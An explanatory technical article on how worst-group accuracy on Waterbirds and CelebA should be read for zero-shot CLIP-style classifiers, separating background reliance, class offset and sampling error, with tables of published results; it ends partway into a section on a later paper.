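# What zero-shot worst-group accuracy measures on Waterbirds and CelebA

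## How the benchmarks work for a trained model, and what changes for a zero-shot one

Machine-learning researchers use two labelled image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, to test whether a classifier relies on a spurious attribute, which is a feature that correlates with the correct label in some data but does not define it. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious attribute is whether the background is water or land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair colours, and the spurious attribute is the person's gender. The usual measure for both is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where it does worst.

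Researchers first used the two benchmarks to test classifiers they had trained on the benchmarks' own images. Many now test CLIP-style models instead. These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images and can sort pictures into classes named in words without any training on the benchmark, which is called zero-shot classification. They often do badly on one group. A common interpretation is that they learned a shortcut from the web data, much as a classifier trained on Waterbirds learns one from Waterbirds. This interpretation is persuasive because of the comparison with trained classifiers, so this section first explains why it is persuasive for them.

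### How the two datasets came about

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing datasets. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), whose photographs are labeled with a species name and a pixel-level outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins and so on) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers) as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a dataset of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Some Places photographs already have birds in them, and *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) rebuilt the set without those photographs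 for its experiments.

Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds, and so set the correlation between background and bird type. In the training split, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test splits, half of each class is on each background, because with the training split's skew, the test split would have too few birds in the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes this deliberate shift between training and test images. The balance holds only within each class, and landbirds still outnumber waterbirds in the test split by about three and a half to one.

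CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs annotated for many traits, and its skew was not designed. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and male gender as the spurious attribute, and kept the official splits. The training split has 162,770 photographs, of which 1,387 show blond men. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond.

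The CelebA test split is skewed in the same way as the training split. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the group counts for every split, and by those counts 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men in the test photographs are blond. Sagawa and colleagues state in a figure caption that the training correlation no longer holds at test time, which is true of Waterbirds but not of CelebA. In CelebA, only scoring each group separately keeps the correlation from inflating the score of a classifier that uses gender.

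| Group | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 180 |

Some papers list the Waterbirds training counts under the wrong classes. Idrissi and colleagues swap waterbird and landbird when they print the four numbers, and so do Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

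### The score and the original results

A group is the set of all images that share one class label $y$ and one attribute value $a$, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images,

$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{acc}_g(f),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The whole score rests on the images of one group, which can be few. For a classifier that gets 47.8% of CelebA's 180 blond men right, one binomial standard deviation is 3.7 points. With the 642 test images of a Waterbirds minority group it is a little under 2.

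Sagawa and colleagues began with a ResNet-50, a common image network, whose weights already came from training on the photo collection ImageNet. They then fitted it to each training split by standard training, which minimises the average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ training images (the papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM):

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

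On Waterbirds the network reached 97.3% average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training split, and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. The Waterbirds network fitted even the 56 waterbirds on land, apparently by memorising them, but this helped little on new images.

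### Why a low score points to a shortcut in a trained model

By itself, a score of 60.0% only measures how often the classifier is wrong. It becomes evidence of a shortcut when combined with what else we know about the classifier. We know exactly how many training images pair each label with each background, and we know the network learned the task from those images. The correlation between label and background also predicts in advance that the rare groups should have lower accuracy.

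Researchers can also change the training and see whether the score moves. The simplest change is to draw images from all groups with equal probability, so that background no longer predicts the label in what the network sees. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues took from earlier work and adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average in the training objective with the loss of the worst group:

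$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, increases it while that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the image's group. This does little for a network that can memorise the training set, because its training loss is then near zero in every group. On CelebA, group DRO with ordinary settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a strong penalty on large network weights, which stops the network from memorising, it reached 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for standard training under the same penalty. In a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for equal sampling of groups and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the three figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%.

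Those gains are smaller after more tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on validation images. Standard training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, against 87.6% and 84.3% for equal sampling of groups. Balancing only the classes, without using the attribute, gave 86.1% and 82.9%. Most of the small remaining gain on CelebA therefore came without addressing the link between hair and gender, though the differences are about as large as the error bars. A low score on blond men can come partly from a classifier's general tendency to predict "blond" too rarely, and equal sampling of groups corrects both that tendency and the gender correlation. The retraining gains are therefore suggestive but somewhat mixed evidence for a shortcut.

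Kirichenko and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the correlation itself. They generated versions of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images, trained the same ImageNet-initialised ResNet-50 on each, and got worst-group accuracies of 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%. When they tested the three networks on birds against plain grey, all three scored about 94%. All three could therefore recognise the birds, but the ones trained on correlated data gave the background too much weight when one was present.

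Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a fourth network only on birds against grey, so that its training images contained no link between background and label, and tested it on the ordinary Waterbirds images. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, almost the same as the 73.8% of the network trained on the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar clutter or something left over from ImageNet may explain this, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Two networks with very different training histories can thus have nearly the same worst-group accuracy, even in the setting for which Waterbirds was made. The evidence for a shortcut comes from comparing results across the 50%, 95% and 100% versions.

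Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, turned a comparison of this kind into a statistic for how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model in the standard way and one with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group, and compare how probable each model makes the correct labels of the worst test group:

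$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}.$$

Here $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$ is the reweighted model and $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the standard one. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, and it rises when Bell and colleagues artificially strengthen the correlation in either dataset. NICO++, a benchmark of objects photographed in varied settings, has worst-group accuracies near 38%, far below the usual figures for Waterbirds. But its $K$ is −0.47, so its worst groups are hard for some reason other than a correlation in the training data.

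### CLIP and zero-shot classification

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford and colleagues pretrained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

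CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of unit length, an embedding, in one common space. A training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ equal to 32,768. Of the $N^2$ ways to match an image in the batch with a text, $N$ are real. Training pushes up the cosine similarity of the real pairs and pushes down that of the other $N^2-N$. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_i$ for that of its text and $s$ for a scale that the model also learns, the loss is

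$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model picks the right text for an image, and the second how well it picks the right image for a text. Any feature that helps match images with their captions lowers this loss, and the lake behind a duck may well do so. This makes a pretraining shortcut a plausible hypothesis even without Waterbirds scores.

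To classify images zero-shot, a researcher writes a prompt for each class, for example "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and embeds the prompts with the text encoder. For an image with embedding $u$ and prompts with embeddings $v_c$, the model's probability for class $c$ and its answer are

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_c}}{\sum_{k}e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}},\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ u\cdot v_c.$$

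With two classes, the model predicts "waterbird" exactly when $u\cdot(v_{\mathrm{water}}-v_{\mathrm{land}})>0$, where $v_{\mathrm{water}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{land}}$ are the vectors for the waterbird and landbird prompts. Radford and colleagues describe the procedure as a logistic regression with no bias term, whose weights come from the text encoder. Neither the weights nor the decision threshold comes from the benchmark's training split.

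Researchers still score these classifiers the way Sagawa and colleagues scored theirs. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), a paper on correcting such models, reports average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between them on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. The correction uses labelled reference images, 56 per group for Waterbirds, whereas plain zero-shot classification, the baseline in such comparisons, needs none.

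### What remains without the training split

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) compared the two situations on Waterbirds. They used a CLIP model's image encoder both zero-shot and with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the encoder's embeddings of the training images. When they raised the correlation in the training split from 95% to 100%, the probe's worst-group accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.5%, while the zero-shot score stayed at 51.3%. With SigLIP 2, a later model of the same family, the probe's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 21.9% and the zero-shot score stayed at 50.9%. The zero-shot scores were bound to stay the same, because Zaazou and Thomas changed only images that the zero-shot classifier never uses. The benchmark's designed correlation therefore cannot explain a zero-shot score of 51.3%.

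Papers still introduce the benchmarks as if the skew in the training set could affect a zero-shot classifier. *SegDebias* (2025), which tests CLIP zero-shot, describes Waterbirds by its skewed training set and gives the share of waterbirds on land as 2%, though the correct figure is 1.2% (56 of 4,795 images). A zero-shot classifier isn't trained on those images, so even if waterbirds on land turn out to be its worst group, their rarity in the training set does not explain why.

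The correlation that might matter for a zero-shot model is in the pretraining data. The benchmark does not report how often captions in that data that name waterbirds go with pictures of water, or how often captions that mention blond hair go with pictures of women. Retraining is also no longer an easy check. There is no fitted classifier to refit with group weights, so the equivalent experiment would be to pretrain CLIP again on altered web data. $K$ has no zero-shot counterpart either, because both models in its formula learn from the training split.

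*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) argues that Waterbirds and CelebA do not challenge multimodal chat models such as GPT-4o-mini zero-shot, because the benchmarks were made for image classifiers trained end to end. That seems too dismissive for CLIP-style classifiers, given their worst-group accuracies near 50% on a task with two answers. The images are evidently hard for these classifiers, but the reason is still an open question.

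Part of the original Waterbirds design also still applies to a zero-shot model. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class in the test split on each background, so waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water should be much alike apart from the background and any effects of pasting the birds onto it. CelebA doesn't allow such a comparison, because blond men and blond women in its photographs may differ in hair shade, hair length or lighting as well as in gender.

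*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) contains an early example of this inference. Its appendix reports a zero-shot test of OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds for signs that the model had learned spurious correlations. Accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% on water and 70.1% on land. Accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Results like these might support any of three claims.

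The most modest claim is only that CLIP's error rate was higher on waterbirds on land than on any other group. The four group accuracies establish this for these images and prompts, up to sampling error.

A stronger claim is attribute reliance, which means that changing only the spurious attribute changes the classifier's answer. If $x(b,a)$ is the image of bird $b$ on background $a$, reliance on the background is the share of birds for which $f(x(b,\text{water}))\neq f(x(b,\text{land}))$. The worst-group accuracy of 70.1% does not give this share, because CLIP could misclassify the other 29.9% on any background. The gap of 18.2 points between the two waterbird groups is more informative. If the birds in the two groups are comparable, it means that at least about 18 in 100 waterbirds would get a different answer if only the background changed. For CelebA, *SegDebias* claims that CLIP often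 relies on gendered facial features when it predicts hair colour, and credits this finding to earlier work. A gap between two CelebA groups is weaker evidence of reliance, because the people in them may differ in other ways.

The strongest claim is that the model relies on the background because backgrounds were correlated with the words for birds in its web pretraining data. That would make the reliance a shortcut in the full sense, and the word "learned" in the appendix of *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* implies this claim. The claim is about what would have happened with different data. Kirichenko and colleagues could test such a claim for a network trained on Waterbirds by generating three versions of the training split with different correlations. The four accuracies come from one CLIP model with one pretraining history, so they don't provide that comparison.

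## How different causes can produce the same score

A zero-shot classifier can fail on waterbirds on land because the land background misleads it, because it predicts "waterbird" too rarely regardless of background, or because it is poor at telling the two kinds of bird apart. A simple model of the classifier's decision shows how each cause affects the four group accuracies, and why the lowest accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause.

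### The decision as a margin

With two prompts, the decision on an image depends on one number, the margin: the image's similarity to the waterbird prompt minus its similarity to the landbird prompt. The classifier answers "waterbird" when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin of an image is

$$m=b+\alpha y+\beta a+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $a$ is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the pull of the bird itself, and $\beta$ is the pull of the background, which is the strength of the classifier's attribute reliance. The constant $b$ is the class offset, a general lean towards one class whatever the bird or background. A negative $b$ favours "landbird". The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that varies between pictures, and the units are such that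 its standard deviation is 1. Real margins may not be normal or equally spread in every group, so the model is only a rough guide to real classifiers.

The classifier is right about a waterbird when the margin is positive and right about a landbird when it is negative. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy on a group is therefore

$$\mathrm{acc}(y,a)=\Phi(\alpha+\beta\,ya+b\,y).$$

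Across the four groups, $ya$ and $y$ take every combination of signs once. In one group both terms count against the classifier, so

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\Phi(\alpha-|\beta|-|b|).$$

Worst-group accuracy thus depends only on the sum of the reliance and the offset, and on how far $\alpha$ exceeds that sum. The four classifiers below all score 59.9%.

| Cause of the low score | α | β | b | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
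|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background reliance | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 96.0 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 96.0 |
| Class offset | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Half of each | 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 84.1 | 59.9 | 84.1 | 96.0 |
| Weak recognition of birds | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

The classifier in the top row uses the background. Its accuracy is 96.0% where bird and background match and 59.9% where they do not. The classifier with only an offset ignores the background. On either background, it classifies 59.9% of waterbirds and 96.0% of landbirds correctly.

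The two classifiers also respond differently to a change of threshold. If the offset classifier answers "waterbird" whenever the margin is above −0.75 instead of above zero, the offset is removed and it scores 84.1% in every group. The same change would make the reliant classifier more accurate on waterbirds on land but less accurate on landbirds on water. Its accuracy on those two groups is equal at the original threshold, so any change makes one of them worse, and its worst-group accuracy cannot rise above 59.9%.

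The minimum discards the pattern that distinguishes these cases, but the four accuracies together retain it. Write $z$ for the value at which $\Phi$ equals a group's accuracy, with the bird first in the subscript and the background second (W for waterbird or water, L for landbird or land). Then

$$\alpha=\tfrac14(z_{WW}+z_{WL}+z_{LW}+z_{LL}),$$
$$\beta=\tfrac14(z_{WW}-z_{WL}+z_{LL}-z_{LW}),\qquad b=\tfrac14(z_{WW}+z_{WL}-z_{LL}-z_{LW}).$$

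There are four accuracies and only three unknowns, so the extra accuracy can be used to check whether the background shifts waterbirds and landbirds equally, as it should.

### What CLIP's four accuracies contain

The results for OpenAI's CLIP in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* resemble the mixed case. Within each class, accuracy is higher when the background matches, which suggests reliance on the background. Accuracy is also lower for waterbirds than for landbirds, whether or not the background matches, which suggests an offset against waterbirds. The formulas give $\alpha\approx1.35$, $\beta\approx0.43$ and $b\approx-0.49$, so on this reading the offset is about as large as the effect of the background.

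The threshold and the background effect both contribute to the accuracy of 70.1% on waterbirds on land. With the best threshold, accuracy on both mismatched groups would be about 82%. With the old threshold but no background effect, accuracy on waterbirds would be about 80%. With the best threshold and no background effect, accuracy on every group would be about 91%. The background effect therefore accounts for about half of the gap between 70% and 91%.

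The same paper has results for two other models. One is a CLIP model trained for the paper on 12 million image-caption pairs. The other is CLIPpy, the paper's modified version of CLIP, which starts from pretrained encoders and summarises an image by taking the maximum of each feature over all positions. The last three columns below are calculated from the published accuracies using the formulas above.

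| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | α | β | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 70.1 | 90.5 | 99.1 | 1.35 | 0.43 | −0.49 |
| CLIP trained on 12 million pairs | 80.2 | 48.1 | 38.8 | 71.7 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| CLIPpy | 76.9 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 0.81 | 0.06 | −0.11 |

Two published models, CLIPpy and OpenAI's CLIP, have fairly similar worst-group accuracy for quite different reasons. CLIPpy scores only 4.8 points higher, but its estimated reliance is about an eighth as large. It loses accuracy mainly because it is worse at recognising the birds.

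*Perceptual Grouping* measures sensitivity to the background by the drop in accuracy within each class. The drops are 32.1 and 32.9 points for the CLIP trained on 12 million pairs and 18.2 and 8.6 points for OpenAI's, even though the estimates of $\beta$ are almost equal for the two models. The CLIP trained on 12 million pairs is much worse at recognising birds, so more of its margins lie near zero, where a shift caused by the background changes the answer.

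The drop for waterbirds in the margin model is

$$\Phi(\alpha+b+\beta)-\Phi(\alpha+b-\beta),$$

which depends on $\alpha$ and $b$ as well as on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.43$, it is 33 points if the average waterbird lies exactly on the threshold and 5 points if it lies two standard deviations above. A difference in accuracy therefore shows roughly how many answers the background changes at the current threshold, which may be all that a user of the classifier needs to know. It does not measure how strongly the background pulls on the margin, and it is unsafe for comparing models whose general accuracy differs.

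The offset alone can reverse which class has the larger drop. In OpenAI's CLIP, the drop is 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. On the margin scale, however, the background shifts landbirds more, with $\beta$ estimated separately at 0.53 for landbirds and 0.33 for waterbirds. At the best threshold, the drops would be about 12 points for waterbirds and 15 for landbirds. The two $\beta$ values differ by about three standard errors, so the check on the model fails slightly here. This may be because land backgrounds make any bird a little easier to classify, or because the margins of landbirds vary less.

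These estimates are also approximate because *Perceptual Grouping* uses an unusual classification procedure, chosen to suit CLIPpy and also applied to the baseline CLIP. The procedure represents each class by the names of its species, adds a third class called "background", and compares the bird classes only at image positions that don't look like background. The main comparison also used larger images than most of the paper's other tests. A plain two-prompt test of the same models could give different values of all three parameters.

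### Correcting the threshold in practice

Researchers have tried changing the threshold on trained classifiers and, separately, on zero-shot ones. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) took networks trained in the standard way and multiplied each class's score by a constant, without retraining. With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. They chose the constants using validation images with group labels.

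This raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8% on CelebA, but only from 76.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds. Seo and Han then used separate constants for each value of the attribute, with a second network to guess each test image's attribute. Separate thresholds for water and land cancel $\beta a$ as well as $b$, and the scores rose further, to 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds.

| Networks from standard training | No change | One threshold | One threshold per attribute value |
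|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 |

Applying the worst-group formula to these scores gives an offset of about 1.35 and a reliance of about 0.25 for CelebA, and an offset of about 0.2 and a reliance of about 0.35 for Waterbirds. So even for trained networks, where the case for a shortcut is strongest, the CelebA score was very low mostly because the networks predicted "blond" too rarely. Consistent with this, Seo and Han found that giving the two classes equal weight during training, without using gender, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 70.6%. On Waterbirds, reliance on the background lowered the score more than the offset did.

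When Seo and Han tuned the rescaling for worst-group accuracy on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.2%. They concede that rescaling does not make a network's features less biased. They add that training methods which raise worst-group accuracy may not do so either, and may mostly adjust predictions.

Zero-shot classifiers have class offsets too. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reassigned CLIP's predictions so that the share of images in each class matched a given label distribution, while keeping the total score of the assignments as high as possible. With two classes, the method ranks the images by margin and splits the ranking at the required share. Given the true class shares, it raised accuracy on all 17 image datasets tested, by nearly 5 points on average. On CUB, the source of the bird images in Waterbirds, species classification accuracy rose from 46.0% to 50.4%.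 The 17 datasets did not include Waterbirds or CelebA.

The correction depends on knowing the class shares. When Shin and colleagues estimated them from ten labelled images per class, zero-shot accuracy fell on 13 of the 17 datasets. On a set of pet photographs, it fell from 83.8% to 71.4%.

Matching the predicted class shares to the true ones would also do little for the worst group of OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Assuming each of its errors was an answer for the other class, it answered "waterbird" for 21.6% of the test images, close to the true share of 22.2%. Its offset is about right for average accuracy, since the margin model puts the best value near −0.5 when waterbirds are this rare. Forcing an even split between the two answers would be worse than doing nothing, because it would mislabel so many landbirds that accuracy on them could not exceed 64%. Worst-group accuracy penalises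 any lean towards the common class, even one that raises average accuracy, so a class offset can lower the score as much as a defect would without always being a defect.

Other methods try to estimate the lean itself and remove it. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) assumes that a zero-shot model favours classes that were common in its pretraining data. It searches for the class frequencies $\pi_c$ whose removal gives the lowest error on the new task. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) estimates the frequencies from unlabelled images instead. Both then correct the model's score $f_c$ for class $c$ in the same way:

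$$f^{\mathrm{corrected}}_c(x)=f_c(x)-\log\pi_c.$$

With two classes, this subtracts the constant $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{water}}/\pi_{\mathrm{land}})$ from the difference in scores. The correction is the same for every background, so it can remove $b$ but does not change $\beta$.

An improvement after such a correction shows that there was an offset, but not that pretraining frequencies caused it. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) describes another cause, "name bias", in which CLIP gives too little probability to some class names, such as an aircraft variant without its manufacturer. If CLIP rarely predicts a class, the cause may therefore be the class's name, or the images may really contain few examples of it. The paper's method prepares a correction for each possibility and uses the images to choose between them. "Landbird" and "waterbird" are unusual words for a caption, so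 name bias is a plausible cause of the offset on Waterbirds. Even if pretraining frequencies did cause the offset, it would not be a shortcut, because it does not involve using the background.

### Which images the average counts

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which papers often report as a sign of a shortcut, depends on how the average weights the groups. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues computed test accuracy in each group and weighted it by the group's share of the skewed training split. Although backgrounds are evenly split in the test images, this weighted average estimates accuracy on new images with the same skew as the training images, which is a sensible quantity for a network trained on them. Seo and Han report the same weighted average for Waterbirds.

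A zero-shot model has no connection with that skew. The averages below, for OpenAI's CLIP and two of the invented classifiers, use the Waterbirds group counts, which *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also list.

| Accuracy | OpenAI's CLIP | Background reliance only | Class offset only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, training-split weights | 96.1 | 94.2 | 87.6 |
| Average, test-split weights | 91.3 | 77.9 | 88.0 |
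| Average, equal weights | 87.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Worst group | 70.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

CLIP's gap is 26 points with the training weights, 21 with the test weights and 17 with equal weights, although its predictions are the same in all three cases. Using the training weights instead of equal weights adds nine points to the gap, even though CLIP never used the training split. With training weights, the average would be 96.6% if the Waterbirds training split had paired every bird with its matching background, and 91.2% if it had put half of each class on each background. A researcher who increased the training correlation and reported this gap would therefore see it grow even for a zero-shot model, and might conclude that the correlation had affected the model.

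The weights can also change which classifier appears to have the greater problem. With training weights, the gap is 34 points for the classifier that relies on the background and 28 for the one with only an offset. With test weights, the gaps are 18 and 28. With equal weights, both gaps are 18. The two mismatched groups make up only 5% of the training split, so they count for little in the average under training weights, which enlarges the gap that background reliance produces. A reported gap is hard to interpret unless the paper states its weights, and gaps computed with different weights are not comparable.

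CelebA needs no such reweighting, because its official test split has nearly the same skew as its training split. But average accuracy on the test images is barely affected by accuracy on the rare group, blond men, who make up 0.9% of the images. A classifier that always predicted "not blond" would have an average accuracy of 86.7% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Sampling error and the bias of a minimum

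Zero-shot classification with fixed prompts has no random training runs, so repeating it gives the same answers. Error bars such as those of Idrissi and colleagues, which come from repeated training, therefore have no counterpart. The test images are still a sample, however. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, use the usual standard error for an accuracy $p$ on a group of $n$ images:

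$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance in subgroups, reports each accuracy with a Wilson score interval, a confidence interval that remains reliable for small groups and for accuracies near 0 or 100%. The 95% interval for CLIP's 70.1% accuracy on waterbirds on land is 66.4% to 73.5%. An accuracy of 50% on CelebA's 180 blond men would have a 95% interval of 42.8% to 57.2%.

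Taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies adds a bias. Let $\mu_g$ be the true accuracy on group $g$ and $Y_g$ the measured one. Each $Y_g$ is right on average, but

$$\mathbb E\big[\min_g Y_g\big]\le\min_g\mathbb E[Y_g]=\min_g\mu_g.$$

An unlucky sample in one group can lower the minimum accuracy, and a lucky sample in another group cannot offset it. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that sampling noise also biases common summaries of the differences between groups, including those based on the best and worst group. These summaries exaggerate the differences, especially when groups are small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the test data, does not remove this bias and adds noise of its own. Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups instead, with a correction for both sources of noise.

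How much this bias matters depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. In the class-offset case above, the two waterbird groups both have a true accuracy of 59.9%, but with 642 images in each, the expected minimum of their measured accuracies is about 58.8%. If all four CelebA groups had a true accuracy of 85%, the expected worst-group accuracy would be about 83.7%, so even a classifier that was equally accurate on every group would appear to have a gap. For OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, the bias is negligible because accuracy on waterbirds on land is 18 points below that of the next group. The bias matters more after a correction has brought the groups' accuracies close together.

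Himmelreich and colleagues recommend upper and lower bounds on worst-group accuracy instead of a single figure. Leaving aside the adjustment for testing several groups at once, the upper bound is the lowest value across the groups of accuracy plus 1.64 standard errors. The lower bound is calculated the same way, but with the 1.64 standard errors subtracted. For OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, the bounds are 73.1% and 67.1%. On CelebA, if a classifier's worst group were blond men and it got half of them right, its bounds would be about six points either side of 50%. A four-point difference between two classifiers on that group amounts to seven photographs.

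## Scores reported across papers, models and benchmarks

Published zero-shot worst-group scores for the same CLIP encoder on Waterbirds differ by about twenty points, while sampling error on a minority group is about two points. Explaining a difference between two models, or between a zero-shot model and a trained one, therefore requires knowing how each score was produced.

### Early zero-shot results

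*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), by Zhang and Ré, is an early survey of zero-shot worst-group accuracy across 11 pretrained models and nine benchmarks. Nine of the models classify images. Seven of these are versions of CLIP, and two are versions of CLOOB, a close relative. For each task, Zhang and Ré tried several prompt templates and used the best one. They also used standard training to fit a linear probe to the same image embeddings.

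The results below are for two of the CLIP encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14. ResNet-50 is the older type of image network that Sagawa and colleagues used. ViT-L/14 is a large vision transformer, which splits the image into square patches 14 pixels wide.

| Encoder and classifier | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
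| ResNet-50, linear probe | 7.9 | 93.5 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 25.7 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| ViT-L/14, linear probe | 65.9 | 97.6 | 28.3 | 94.7 |

On the worst Waterbirds group, ViT-L/14 scores 58 points higher than ResNet-50 with a probe but 11 points lower zero-shot. A low zero-shot score is therefore poor evidence that the image embeddings lack information about the bird. Zhang and Ré make the same point using a method that trains a small network on top of the frozen embeddings. It reached 83.7% on the worst Waterbirds group with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with ViT-L/14. The embeddings contained the information, but classifying with the two text prompts used it poorly. This is equally consistent with background reliance and with a badly placed threshold.

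The largest gap in the survey between average and worst-group accuracy is on Living-17, a benchmark with no designed spurious attribute. The task is to name a broad class of animal, such as "ape", and the groups are the narrower kinds within each class, such as gibbons and gorillas. CLIP with ResNet-50 averaged 86.7% but got only 6.0% of the worst group right. Perhaps the name of a broad class fits some of its members badly. Living-17 also has dozens of groups, which lowers the minimum. A zero-shot model can therefore have a far lower worst-group accuracy than any reported on Waterbirds, even without a misleading background or gender.

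### Zero-shot CLIP against standard training

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compare zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier they fitted to CLIP's image features by standard training.

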